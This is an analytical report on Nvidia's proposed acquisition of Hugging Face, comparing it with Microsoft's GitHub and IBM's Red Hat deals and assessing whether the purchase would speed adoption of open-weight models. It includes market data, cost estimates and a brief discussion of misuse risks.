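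Microsoft has since made Copilot easier for GitHub customers to adopt than competing tools, but it hasn't shut those tools out. *GitHub Universe* (Constantin, 2026) reports that since October 28, 2026, companies that pay for GitHub Enterprise have been able to use every Copilot feature without a separate subscription, paying only for the AI credits they use. A competing tool usually needs a new contract and another round of approvals. But other companies' coding tools still work with GitHub, and Copilot itself has offered models from Anthropic and Google since 2024, so the customers' threat to leave has never been properly tested.

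This mild kind of favoritism would also make sense for Nvidia. Developers can still use "any tool", but Microsoft's Copilot is already on GitHub. This was hard to foresee, because Copilot didn't exist when the Commission made its decision. Microsoft told the Commission that it had no concrete plans for data such as pull requests and bug reports, and didn't see what value they could bring. AI companies now use such data to train and test coding agents, so regulators who review the Hugging Face deal should be wary of any claim that the Hub's usage records have little commercial value.

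### The loss of a separate chief executive

Microsoft limited GitHub's independence from the beginning. Nadella wrote in his 2018 post that GitHub's chief executive would report to a Microsoft executive vice president. In August 2025 Thomas Dohmke, Friedman's successor, announced that he was leaving, and Microsoft didn't replace him. GitHub's managers joined CoreAI, Microsoft's AI engineering division. Jay Parikh, who runs CoreAI, presented the new products at GitHub's conference in October 2026.

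This change was entirely Microsoft's doing, since an independent company needs a chief executive. It came almost seven years after the sale closed and is hard to reconcile with Friedman's promise that GitHub would operate independently "as a community, platform, and business".

It is less clear how much GitHub's users lost. They can still write in any language and deploy to Amazon's or Google's cloud. But GitHub told its staff in October 2025 that it would move its systems to Microsoft's cloud and delay some new features to do so. Soon afterward, the Zig programming language project moved to Codeberg, a nonprofit host, complaining about neglected bugs and GitHub's focus on AI.

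Microsoft promised to keep GitHub open and independent. GitHub is still open, but it is no longer independent. This should reassure people who only want to download models, because Huang has also promised openness, but it should worry anyone counting on Delangue and his team to resist Nvidia in ten years.

### What Red Hat did under IBM

IBM completed its $34 billion purchase of Red Hat in July 2019. It promised to preserve Red Hat's independence, neutrality and commitment to open source.

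IBM has done well at keeping Red Hat neutral between clouds, so Andersen's optimism has a solid basis on this point. IBM sells cloud services itself, yet Red Hat's Linux still runs on Amazon's, Microsoft's and Google's clouds. LinuxInsider reports that Red Hat's AI software runs on any accelerator, including AMD's chips and Google's TPUs, and that Red Hat's revenue doubled in the five years after the sale.

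People who used Red Hat's work for free fared worse. Red Hat sells subscriptions to its main product, Red Hat Enterprise Linux. Because the source code was public, volunteers removed Red Hat's trademarks, compiled the code and gave away a nearly identical system called CentOS Linux. Web hosts, universities and many small companies relied on it. Red Hat took over the CentOS project in 2014, years before IBM bought the company.

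In December 2020, 17 months after the IBM deal closed, Red Hat announced that it would end support for CentOS Linux 8 in December 2021 instead of 2029. It would focus on CentOS Stream, which previews the next update of Red Hat's paid Linux product instead of copying the current version. Red Hat said this would give outsiders more chance to contribute. It also began letting people run the paid product for free on up to 16 machines. But many users had installed CentOS 8 expecting updates until 2029, and they had no contract that entitled them to those updates.

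Gregory Kurtzer, a co-founder of CentOS, started Rocky Linux as a replacement, and the company CloudLinux started another, AlmaLinux. Both had released working systems by June 2021, six months before support for CentOS Linux 8 ended.

In June 2023, Red Hat made its paid product harder to copy by giving the exact source code only to customers and partners instead of publishing it. The most important license involved, the GPL, requires a company to offer source code to people who receive the software, not to the whole public. Red Hat's contracts also let it drop customers who pass the code on. Mike McGrath, a Red Hat vice president, argued that companies merely rebuilding and reselling the code added nothing and threatened the business that paid for the work.

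The copies survived this too, but their developers had to change how they worked. Rocky Linux took source code from public software packages and from machines rented by the hour. AlmaLinux stopped trying to make an exact copy and aimed only to run the same applications. Oracle, SUSE and Kurtzer's company CIQ formed a group called OpenELA to share source code.

Red Hat said that IBM had no part in these decisions, and its earlier history makes this believable. In 2011, as an independent company, it began publishing its changes to the Linux kernel as one combined patch instead of separate ones, which made them harder for Oracle to reuse. Red Hat always had a reason to limit free copies of its main product. IBM may still have added pressure, because it had paid $34 billion for Red Hat and would have expected growth, but there is no public evidence that it ordered the changes. An independent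 Red Hat would probably have done something similar, perhaps later.

### How the Hub compares

| | GitHub under Microsoft | Red Hat under IBM | The Hub under Nvidia, if the sale closes |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the owner sells | Software, cloud services, AI coding tools | Consulting, software, mainframes, cloud services | Mainly AI chips and the systems built around them |
| Do rivals depend on the platform? | Partly: their customers keep code there | Yes: rival clouds offer it, and Oracle copies it | Yes: rival chipmakers need its software, and rival labs its audience |
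| How easily can users leave? | Easily with code, less easily with an audience | Free users had replacements within months | Easily with files they have, much less easily for new models |
| How long did promises hold? | Openness: eight years so far. Separate chief executive: almost seven | Support for rival clouds: seven years so far. Free CentOS, which IBM never promised: 17 months | Not yet tested |

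GitHub's users could leave more easily than the Hub's. Each developer normally has a full copy of a project's code and history on their own computer, as GitHub's customers confirmed to the European Commission. Most public projects also had no contributors except their creator, who could move without persuading anybody else. According to the Commission's decision, Microsoft identified mass departures as a risk when it first considered buying GitHub.

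Developers who use the Hub depend mostly on files that other people made. They can keep the models they have downloaded, but they can't make thousands of publishers upload new ones elsewhere. Nvidia would therefore have less reason to fear that users would leave than Microsoft had with GitHub.

Red Hat's critics also had a legal right to modify and share the disputed source code, so Kurtzer could rebuild what Red Hat took away. Hub users have similar rights to the Transformers library, but no license would entitle anyone to the Hub's search rankings, usage records or free storage.

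IBM also had a stronger financial reason than Nvidia to keep its acquisition's customers. Red Hat had about $3.4 billion in yearly revenue when IBM agreed to buy it, roughly a tenth of the purchase price and 4 percent of IBM's own revenue. Much of Red Hat's revenue came from customers who ran its software on other companies' clouds, and IBM would have lost that revenue by driving them away. Hugging Face's revenue is about 0.04 percent of Nvidia's.

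When Microsoft bought GitHub in 2018, it had between 5 and 15 percent of the cloud market, by the Commission's estimate, and wanted to win over programmers who had avoided its products for years. Nvidia already has most of the developers it wants, so it has less trust to gain from good behavior, but also fewer new customers to gain from favoring its own products. Hugging Face already uses Nvidia GPUs for its paid hosting, according to Fortune, so Nvidia may have little room to favor its own chips there.

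GitHub and Red Hat are therefore somewhat more favorable cases than the Hub. The analysts are right that a large company can own a platform its competitors use and keep it open for years, but Nvidia wouldn't necessarily have the same reasons to do so.

### Why two cases prove little

Andersen and Su picked well-known deals that most people consider successful. Oracle's purchase of Sun Microsystems in 2010 suggests a much gloomier view, though its results were mixed. Within a year, Oracle had stopped developing OpenSolaris, Sun's open-source operating system, and many volunteers had left its OpenOffice project to start LibreOffice. But Sun's database, MySQL, stayed open source.

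Two cases would be too few to generalize from even if they were chosen at random. If half of all such takeovers went badly, two chosen at random would both go well a quarter of the time. GitHub and Red Hat are also not very good tests of Nvidia's particular conflict of interest, because neither Microsoft nor IBM bought a platform mainly to support chip sales.

We can't know what GitHub or Red Hat would have become on its own. GitLab is the closest comparison for GitHub, and it restricted its free service while GitHub was expanding. This suggests that an independent Hugging Face that needed to make a profit could also make some of the changes people would blame on Nvidia, such as lowering limits on free storage. But GitLab was smaller and had a different business, so this is weak evidence.

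The precedents are a useful guide to where and when to look for changes. The people who lost most had relied on something that the owner never clearly promised, such as nine more years of free updates. Most of the damage also came late. Inside the Suits plans to check Nvidia's promises when the deal closes and again a year later. On that schedule, the final check would have come five months before Red Hat's CentOS announcement and nearly six years before GitHub lost its chief executive.

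## Whether the deal will speed the adoption of open-weight models

Several analysts think Nvidia's ownership would lead more people to use open-weight models, mostly because Nvidia is much richer than Hugging Face. They made these forecasts in late August and early September 2026, when the deal was a rumor or had just become official, and none of them estimated how large the effect would be or when it would happen.

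### Who expects faster adoption, and why

Sid Nag of Tekonyx told Fierce Network that the purchase could speed adoption by giving Hugging Face more capital, computing power and support for business customers. Nag also warned of an Nvidia-centered marketplace. The money could attract users, but if Hugging Face then favored Nvidia, some of those who run models on other chips could leave.

Melissa Otto, who heads Visible Alpha research at S&P Global, told Axios that Hugging Face "likely needs deeper pockets to scale" and to help open-source AI spread. But Hugging Face was close to profitability and had reportedly turned down money before, so it could probably have paid for growth without selling itself to Nvidia.

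Kerravala (2026), in *Nvidia's Hugging Face deal is a bet on open models*, thinks model quality stopped being the main obstacle for companies some time ago. They now struggle to choose a model, prove it safe, test it on their own data, run it economically and defend the choice to a risk committee. Nvidia has said it would invest in reliability, safety, evaluation and deployment, which closely match that list. Kerravala's forecast is the easiest to check later because he names the tasks that should become easier.

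Nvidia's sales partners were just as hopeful in CRN's *Nvidia’s $12.9B Hugging Face Deal Will Aid Enterprise AI Push*. Andy Lin of Mark III Systems said most large companies want a central system that runs open models as an alternative to closed ones, and he expects the Hub to supply it. C.R. Howdyshell of Advizex thought Nvidia could now drive adoption quickly. Christopher Cyr of Sterling Computers suggested that a company using 40 million tokens could run 30 million of them on an open model of its own and buy the rest from a closed lab.

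All three firms have won Nvidia partner awards, and they earn money by installing the hardware that such a company would need. They know what customers ask for, but they were unlikely to tell a trade magazine that the deal would fail. The one skeptic CRN found in the business, a director at a large systems integrator who asked not to be named, said most clients don't want to get halfway through a trial of a Chinese model and then have the board shut it down.

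Those who doubt that the deal will speed adoption have less at stake in it. David Linthicum of Linthicum Research wrote on LinkedIn that Nvidia and Hugging Face hoped to achieve more together than apart but would achieve less, because their cultures and customer relationships are so different. Nick Patience of the Futurum Group, who expects better tools for vetting models, told CIO Dive that the deal would hardly affect companies' costs, since most get their models directly from a cloud or AI company. He also saw a risk that customers would lose bargaining power over time.

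### Downloads, companies and share of use

These forecasts all use the word "adoption", which can mean more downloads, more companies running open-weight models, or a larger share of all AI use. One of these can increase without the others, since a company can download a model once and use it heavily.

Downloads are the easiest measure of adoption to count, but the least informative. Qwen's roughly 2 billion downloads from the Hub this year include many repeat requests. If Nvidia announced a year after the deal closed that downloads had doubled, automated testing might explain the increase.

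The best recent evidence on adoption by companies is a survey of 1,494 developers that Mozilla ran with a research firm in May 2026. SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%* reports that 79 percent of them used open models, 71 percent used closed ones, and half used both. Only 51 percent of the open-model users had a model in production (in a product or system that people rely on), compared with 63 percent of the closed-model users. These figures imply that about 40 percent of all the developers had an open model in production and 45 percent had a closed one.

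The survey covered people already adding AI to their applications, so the share among companies in general must be lower. In August, *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches* (Kulp, 2026) described open-weight models as "far from the norm" in business. Scott Likens, chief AI engineer at the consulting firm PwC, told Kulp that clients were experimenting but that he didn't see use at scale. More than a third of the large companies surveyed by the venture capital firm a16z preferred closed models, and that preference was growing, The Decoder reported.

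Share of use is usually measured in tokens, and the figures vary enormously.

| Where | When in 2026 | Open-weight share of tokens | Open-weight share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter | Latest snapshot | 69.1% | Not reported |
| Vercel's gateway | July | 36% | Nearly 9% |
| Vercel's gateway | August | 56% | Not reported |
| Databricks | Early November | 30.9% | Not reported |
| US companies, by Menlo's estimate | September | 19% | 4% |

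Tomasz Tunguz, a venture capitalist, calculated the open-weight share of OpenRouter traffic, counting only traffic to models he could identify as open or closed. OpenRouter and Vercel pass developers' requests on to many models, so they attract people who like to compare prices and switch. A company with a direct contract with OpenAI doesn't appear in their figures. The open-weight share on Vercel reached a record 62 percent on August 22, but Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* cautions against treating it as a share of the whole market.

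Databricks, which sells data and AI services, has more conventional business customers. Its figure covers more than 10,000 organizations but includes only the tokens they send to models that Databricks hosts, according to Le Monde Informatique's *IA en entreprise* (2026).

Companies' use of open models grew 22.5-fold in a year, to about 2.9 quadrillion tokens a month, while their use of closed models grew 12.1-fold, according to the broadest estimate, in Menlo Ventures' *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* (November 3). Menlo invests in Anthropic, so it has an interest in showing that money flows to closed labs. The report's core data come from a survey of 400 US business decision-makers between September 8 and 26, according to a Chinese news account, 观察者网's *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (2026).

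Menlo puts agents' traffic on OpenRouter at 130.9 trillion tokens a week, or 80 percent of the total, so the whole service handles about 0.7 quadrillion a month. If 2.9 quadrillion a month is 19 percent of companies' use, companies use about 15 quadrillion in all, roughly twenty times OpenRouter's traffic. Open-weight models' share of business use is therefore probably much closer to a fifth than to two thirds.

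*全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍* (岳, 2026) reports that open models' share of spending fell from 6 to 4 percent while their share of use rose. The two shares diverged because open models cost an average of $0.13 per million tokens and closed ones about $0.70. Out of every 100 million tokens, the 19 million on open models cost about $2.50 and the 81 million on closed models about $57, so open models make up about 4 percent of the bill. A company could therefore move a large part of its work to open models with little visible change in its suppliers' accounts.

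### How far behind the models are

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) is the most current comparison of quality. For each open-weight model, it counts the days since a publicly available closed model first scored at least as well on a common index. On December 3, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The closed leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

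That lag was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on November 4. It grows daily until someone releases a better open-weight model, so the figure depends on the date of measurement. Epoch AI, using a different index, found an average lag of four months since January.

Open models may be further behind closed ones on unfamiliar work. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 tests and estimated that open models were 4 to 6 months behind on tests with public questions, but 8 to 10 months behind on tests with secret ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, which can raise their models' scores.

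A company that refuses to use Chinese models also faces a wider gap. The best American open-weight model in Raschka's comparison, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Ergo still gives such companies a much better option than they had before Amazon published it on December 1.

Open-weight models' lag of a few months behind closed ones makes little difference for much everyday work. In Databricks' own programming tests, DeepSeek V4.1 and GLM 5.3 both succeeded 93.1 percent of the time, compared with 89.1 percent for Claude Opus 5.5. Closed models keep a clearer lead in expert work. Mozilla reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 92 points higher than Kimi K3 on a test of professional tasks that uses chess-style ratings. A gap of that size means graders would prefer Fable 5's answer about 63 percent of the time.

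### What a richer Hub could fix

Mozilla also asked 1,411 developers what they found difficult about open models. They could name several things, and 12 percent had no major difficulty.

| Difficulty | Share of developers | Could a richer Hub help? |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of computing and infrastructure | 27% | A little, through more efficient software |
| Security, privacy or compliance | 26% | Partly, by scanning files and recording where models came from |
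| Maintenance and updates | 24% | Partly, by managing versions for customers |
| Deployment, hosting or scaling | 23% | Yes, with easier hosting |
| Lack of specialized support | 22% | Yes, by hiring support staff |
| Evaluating or comparing models | 18% | Yes, with independent tests |
| Models not good enough | 17% | Hardly, since the labs determine this |

The table supports Kerravala's diagnosis. Poor performance is near the bottom, and several of the more common complaints are about work that a platform could do for its customers.

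SlashData also found that the share of professional developers with closed models in production rises from 54 percent at small businesses to 73 percent at the largest, while the share with open models rises only from 53 to 57 percent. It concludes that individual companies can't overcome the obstacles to using open models by spending more, and that better shared tools would help more than better models. That may be right, but large companies also have stricter security reviews and existing contracts with closed suppliers, which better tools might not change.

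Nvidia's interests help least with cost, the most common complaint. Nvidia could make open models much cheaper to run by charging less for its chips, and it doesn't need to own the Hub to do that.

Running a model privately is cheap only if the server stays busy. A server rented at $20 an hour costs about $175,000 a year whether or not anyone uses it, and the same money would buy 250 billion tokens from closed models at Menlo's average price. Companies that need fewer tokens can rent an open model from an inference provider, but closed labs sell cheap models too. In Databricks' tests, the closed model GPT-6 Luna matched Claude Opus 5.5 at $0.05 per task, compared with $1.62 for Opus.

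Legal risk is also mostly beyond the Hub's control. Menlo estimates that 89 percent of US companies' spending on open models goes to Chinese ones, with Kimi alone taking 61 percent. The director who spoke to CRN may still be right that most clients are wary, because wary clients don't buy open models and so aren't counted in that total. Investment in Hugging Face would not help those clients predict what the US government will do next year.

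Nvidia could offer to cover customers' legal costs for models it had checked. Large customers would probably welcome that, but Nvidia would have to decide which models to check first, and its own Nemotron models would be the obvious candidates. A list of approved models would help hesitant companies choose, but it would also be a very effective way to favor Nvidia.

Better tools on the Hub would also reach only some companies. Fewer than a third get models through a hub or marketplace, according to Futurum. Many of the rest use open-weight models through a cloud service that has already chosen, tested and installed them. Amazon or Databricks is solving the problems on Kerravala's list for these companies, and may do so regardless of who owns the Hub.

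Constellation Research's *Nvidia’s $12.93 billion Hugging Face acquisition validates open weight models* (2026) suggests that companies need a wide choice of open models to adapt to their own business. The Hub offers a much wider choice than a cloud catalogue. But few companies need the Hub's 3 million models yet. Only 10 percent of the AI developers in Menlo's report trained models further this year, up from 6 percent, and nine in ten of those relied on an outside partner.

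### The target of 100 million users

Fierce Network's *Nvidia to acquire Hugging Face in $12.9B AI infrastructure deal* reports that Delangue aims to grow from 18 million users to 100 million, without a firm deadline. To get there in n years, he would need a yearly growth rate g that satisfies 18 × (1 + g)ⁿ = 100.

| Years to reach 100 million | Growth needed per year | New users in the final year |
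|---|---|---|
| 3 | 77% | 44 million |
| 5 | 41% | 29 million |
| 7 | 28% | 22 million |

On the three-year path, the Hub would have to add more than twice its present number of users in the final year. GitHub's user base has grown by an average of about 29 percent a year since Microsoft bought it. At that rate, the Hub would need almost seven years to reach the same total.

The Hub has been growing faster than that, at least in number of models. Laufer and colleagues mapped 1.86 million in 2025, the Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* cites a count of over two million from this year's Stanford AI Index, and Hugging Face had 2.96 million by August 2026. The first and last counts imply growth of about 59 percent in roughly a year. If the number of users grew as fast, it would pass 100 million in under four years even without Nvidia's help.

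The number of models is a poor measure of the number of people, though, because one hobbyist can upload hundreds and software can upload more. Growth also tends to slow as a site gets bigger. Three years looks very ambitious, but five looks possible if AI keeps attracting people who have never thought of themselves as developers.

Reaching the user target would be weak evidence of adoption. Anyone can now download a public model without an account. If Nvidia began to require one, or gave every member of its developer program a Hugging Face login, the number of users would jump without anyone running an additional model.

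### What has changed since September

The steepest growth in the use of open-weight models came before the deal. *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI* (Gillin, 2026) reports that their share of tokens on Vercel's gateway rose from 7 percent in December 2025 to 56 percent in August 2026. On OpenRouter, Chinese open models went from a small fraction of use in March to more than half by July, according to Asplund's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*. Gillin's article describes Nvidia as having already paid for Hugging Face, but it dates from late November, after the growth it reports. The boom in open models more likely led to the purchase than resulted from it.

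Adoption figures have moved less since the announcement. The open-weight share at Databricks rose from 7.3 percent in July to about 33 percent in September, then settled at around 31 percent while OpenAI was cutting its prices sharply. On OpenRouter, Chinese models moved ahead of American ones in the spring and stayed ahead through the week ending November 1, their 27th in a row, according to *美国企业支付开源模型费用89%流向中国* (吕, 2026).

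Nobody seems to have reported a large publisher leaving the Hub. Morningstar's *Nvidia*, a note to investors, predicted that model builders would stay unless Nvidia ran the site to favor itself. Small publishers could have stopped uploading without anyone noticing. Firms that are building private mirrors, such as noze, still use the Hub.

Nvidia's ownership can't have caused any of these movements, because Nvidia doesn't own the Hub yet. The announcement could have had some effect, for instance by reassuring a hesitant company or making AMD's customers look elsewhere, but too much else was happening to isolate that effect. DeepSeek at least doubled the price of its output in mid-August, OpenAI cut its prices, Moonshot released a stronger Kimi in the autumn, and Amazon published Ergo in December. Tunguz found that open models' traffic on OpenRouter jumps with each cluster of releases and then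 stays at the new level.

The trend also had a good explanation unrelated to Nvidia. *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (Interconnects, 2026), published before the deal, predicted that open models would gain share in repetitive automated work and that economics would matter more than ability in the long run.

### A test for after closing

Comparing the Hub with other places that offer the same models would be a better test of the deal's effect than comparing adoption before and after the sale. A before-and-after comparison would credit Nvidia with any growth caused by good models that Chinese labs released in between. A new Kimi model or a price cut by OpenAI should affect all of these places, while better tools on the Hub should mainly affect the Hub.

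Researchers could do this in four steps:

1. Before the sale closes, publish a list of several hundred open-weight models that people can get both from the Hub and from another site, such as ModelScope or Ollama, and a rule for adding new ones.
2. Count each user at most once a day per model, as Longpre and colleagues did, to remove most of the repeat requests.
3. Measure a full year ending in mid-August 2026, before the first reports of the deal, and a full year after closing. Leave out the months between.
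4. Divide the growth on the Hub by the growth elsewhere.

If downloads grew by 60 percent on the Hub and 45 percent elsewhere, Hub downloads would be about 10 percent higher than expected (1.60 ÷ 1.45 ≈ 1.10). The researchers would also have to check that the sites had grown at similar rates in earlier years. If their growth rates already differed, the 10 percent might only continue an old trend.

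This test has two weaknesses. The Hub could win users from Ollama without anyone new adopting open models, so researchers would also need to look at the combined total. Ollama also relies on software that Nvidia's employees would maintain, so improvements to that software would raise the numbers for both the Hub and Ollama and hide part of the deal's effect. The test would also require Hugging Face to share its detailed records, which a competition authority could ask for as a condition of approval.

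Because downloads would still not show whether more companies were running the models, someone could repeat the Mozilla and SlashData survey to see whether the 12-point gap in production narrows faster among developers who use the Hub than among those who get open models from a cloud company. If Kerravala is right, complaints about evaluation and deployment should fall most. A survey of the same size could easily miss a change in the gap of less than about six points, so it would be better to survey more people, or the same people twice.

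Nvidia could measure most clearly whether its new tools speed adoption by giving them to a random half of Hugging Face's business customers for the first three months and comparing the two halves' use of open-weight models. Even if the tools helped, the purchase may not have been necessary, since an independent Hugging Face might have built similar ones more slowly.

### What faster adoption would mean for governance

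More users would mean more people who could inspect a model and report its faults. A company running its own copy can also keep a version it has tested instead of accepting its supplier's changes. But these benefits depend on people doing the inspecting and testing, and the low share of developers who retrain models suggests that most customers use them as released.

Wider adoption would also give customers more suppliers to choose from. Menlo estimates that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google received 69 percent of what companies spent on using AI this year, up from 50 percent last year. When reporters asked about antitrust concerns, Delangue argued that the deal would spread power more widely, because closed labs now have so much of it. The deal could plausibly reduce the labs' share of power, but a company that left OpenAI for a model it found on Nvidia's site and ran on Nvidia's chips would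 depend on Nvidia for both distribution and hardware.

The drawback of faster adoption is more copies that nobody can recall, though the three kinds of adoption differ in how many they add. When a company switches from a closed model to Kimi on an inference provider's machines, Kimi's share of use rises but the number of copies may not, and the provider can still watch for misuse and cut off a customer. Downloads add copies that nobody can recall, but the thousandth copy of a dangerous model probably adds much less risk than the first, unless it reaches someone who couldn't have used the model before.

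Easier tools can therefore do harm as well as good. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October experiment in which GLM 5.3 turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks on six releases of the browser. Firefox's developers publish these fixes in the source code before the updated browser reaches users, so attackers with their own copy of the model could do the same during the delay. Defenders can use the model too, and Firefox's developers can shorten the delay.

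Software that lets a hospital run a model without hiring specialists would also help criminals who lack the expertise to run one themselves. Hugging Face could reduce this risk by excluding models altered for hacking from its easiest deployment tools, even when it continued to host the files.
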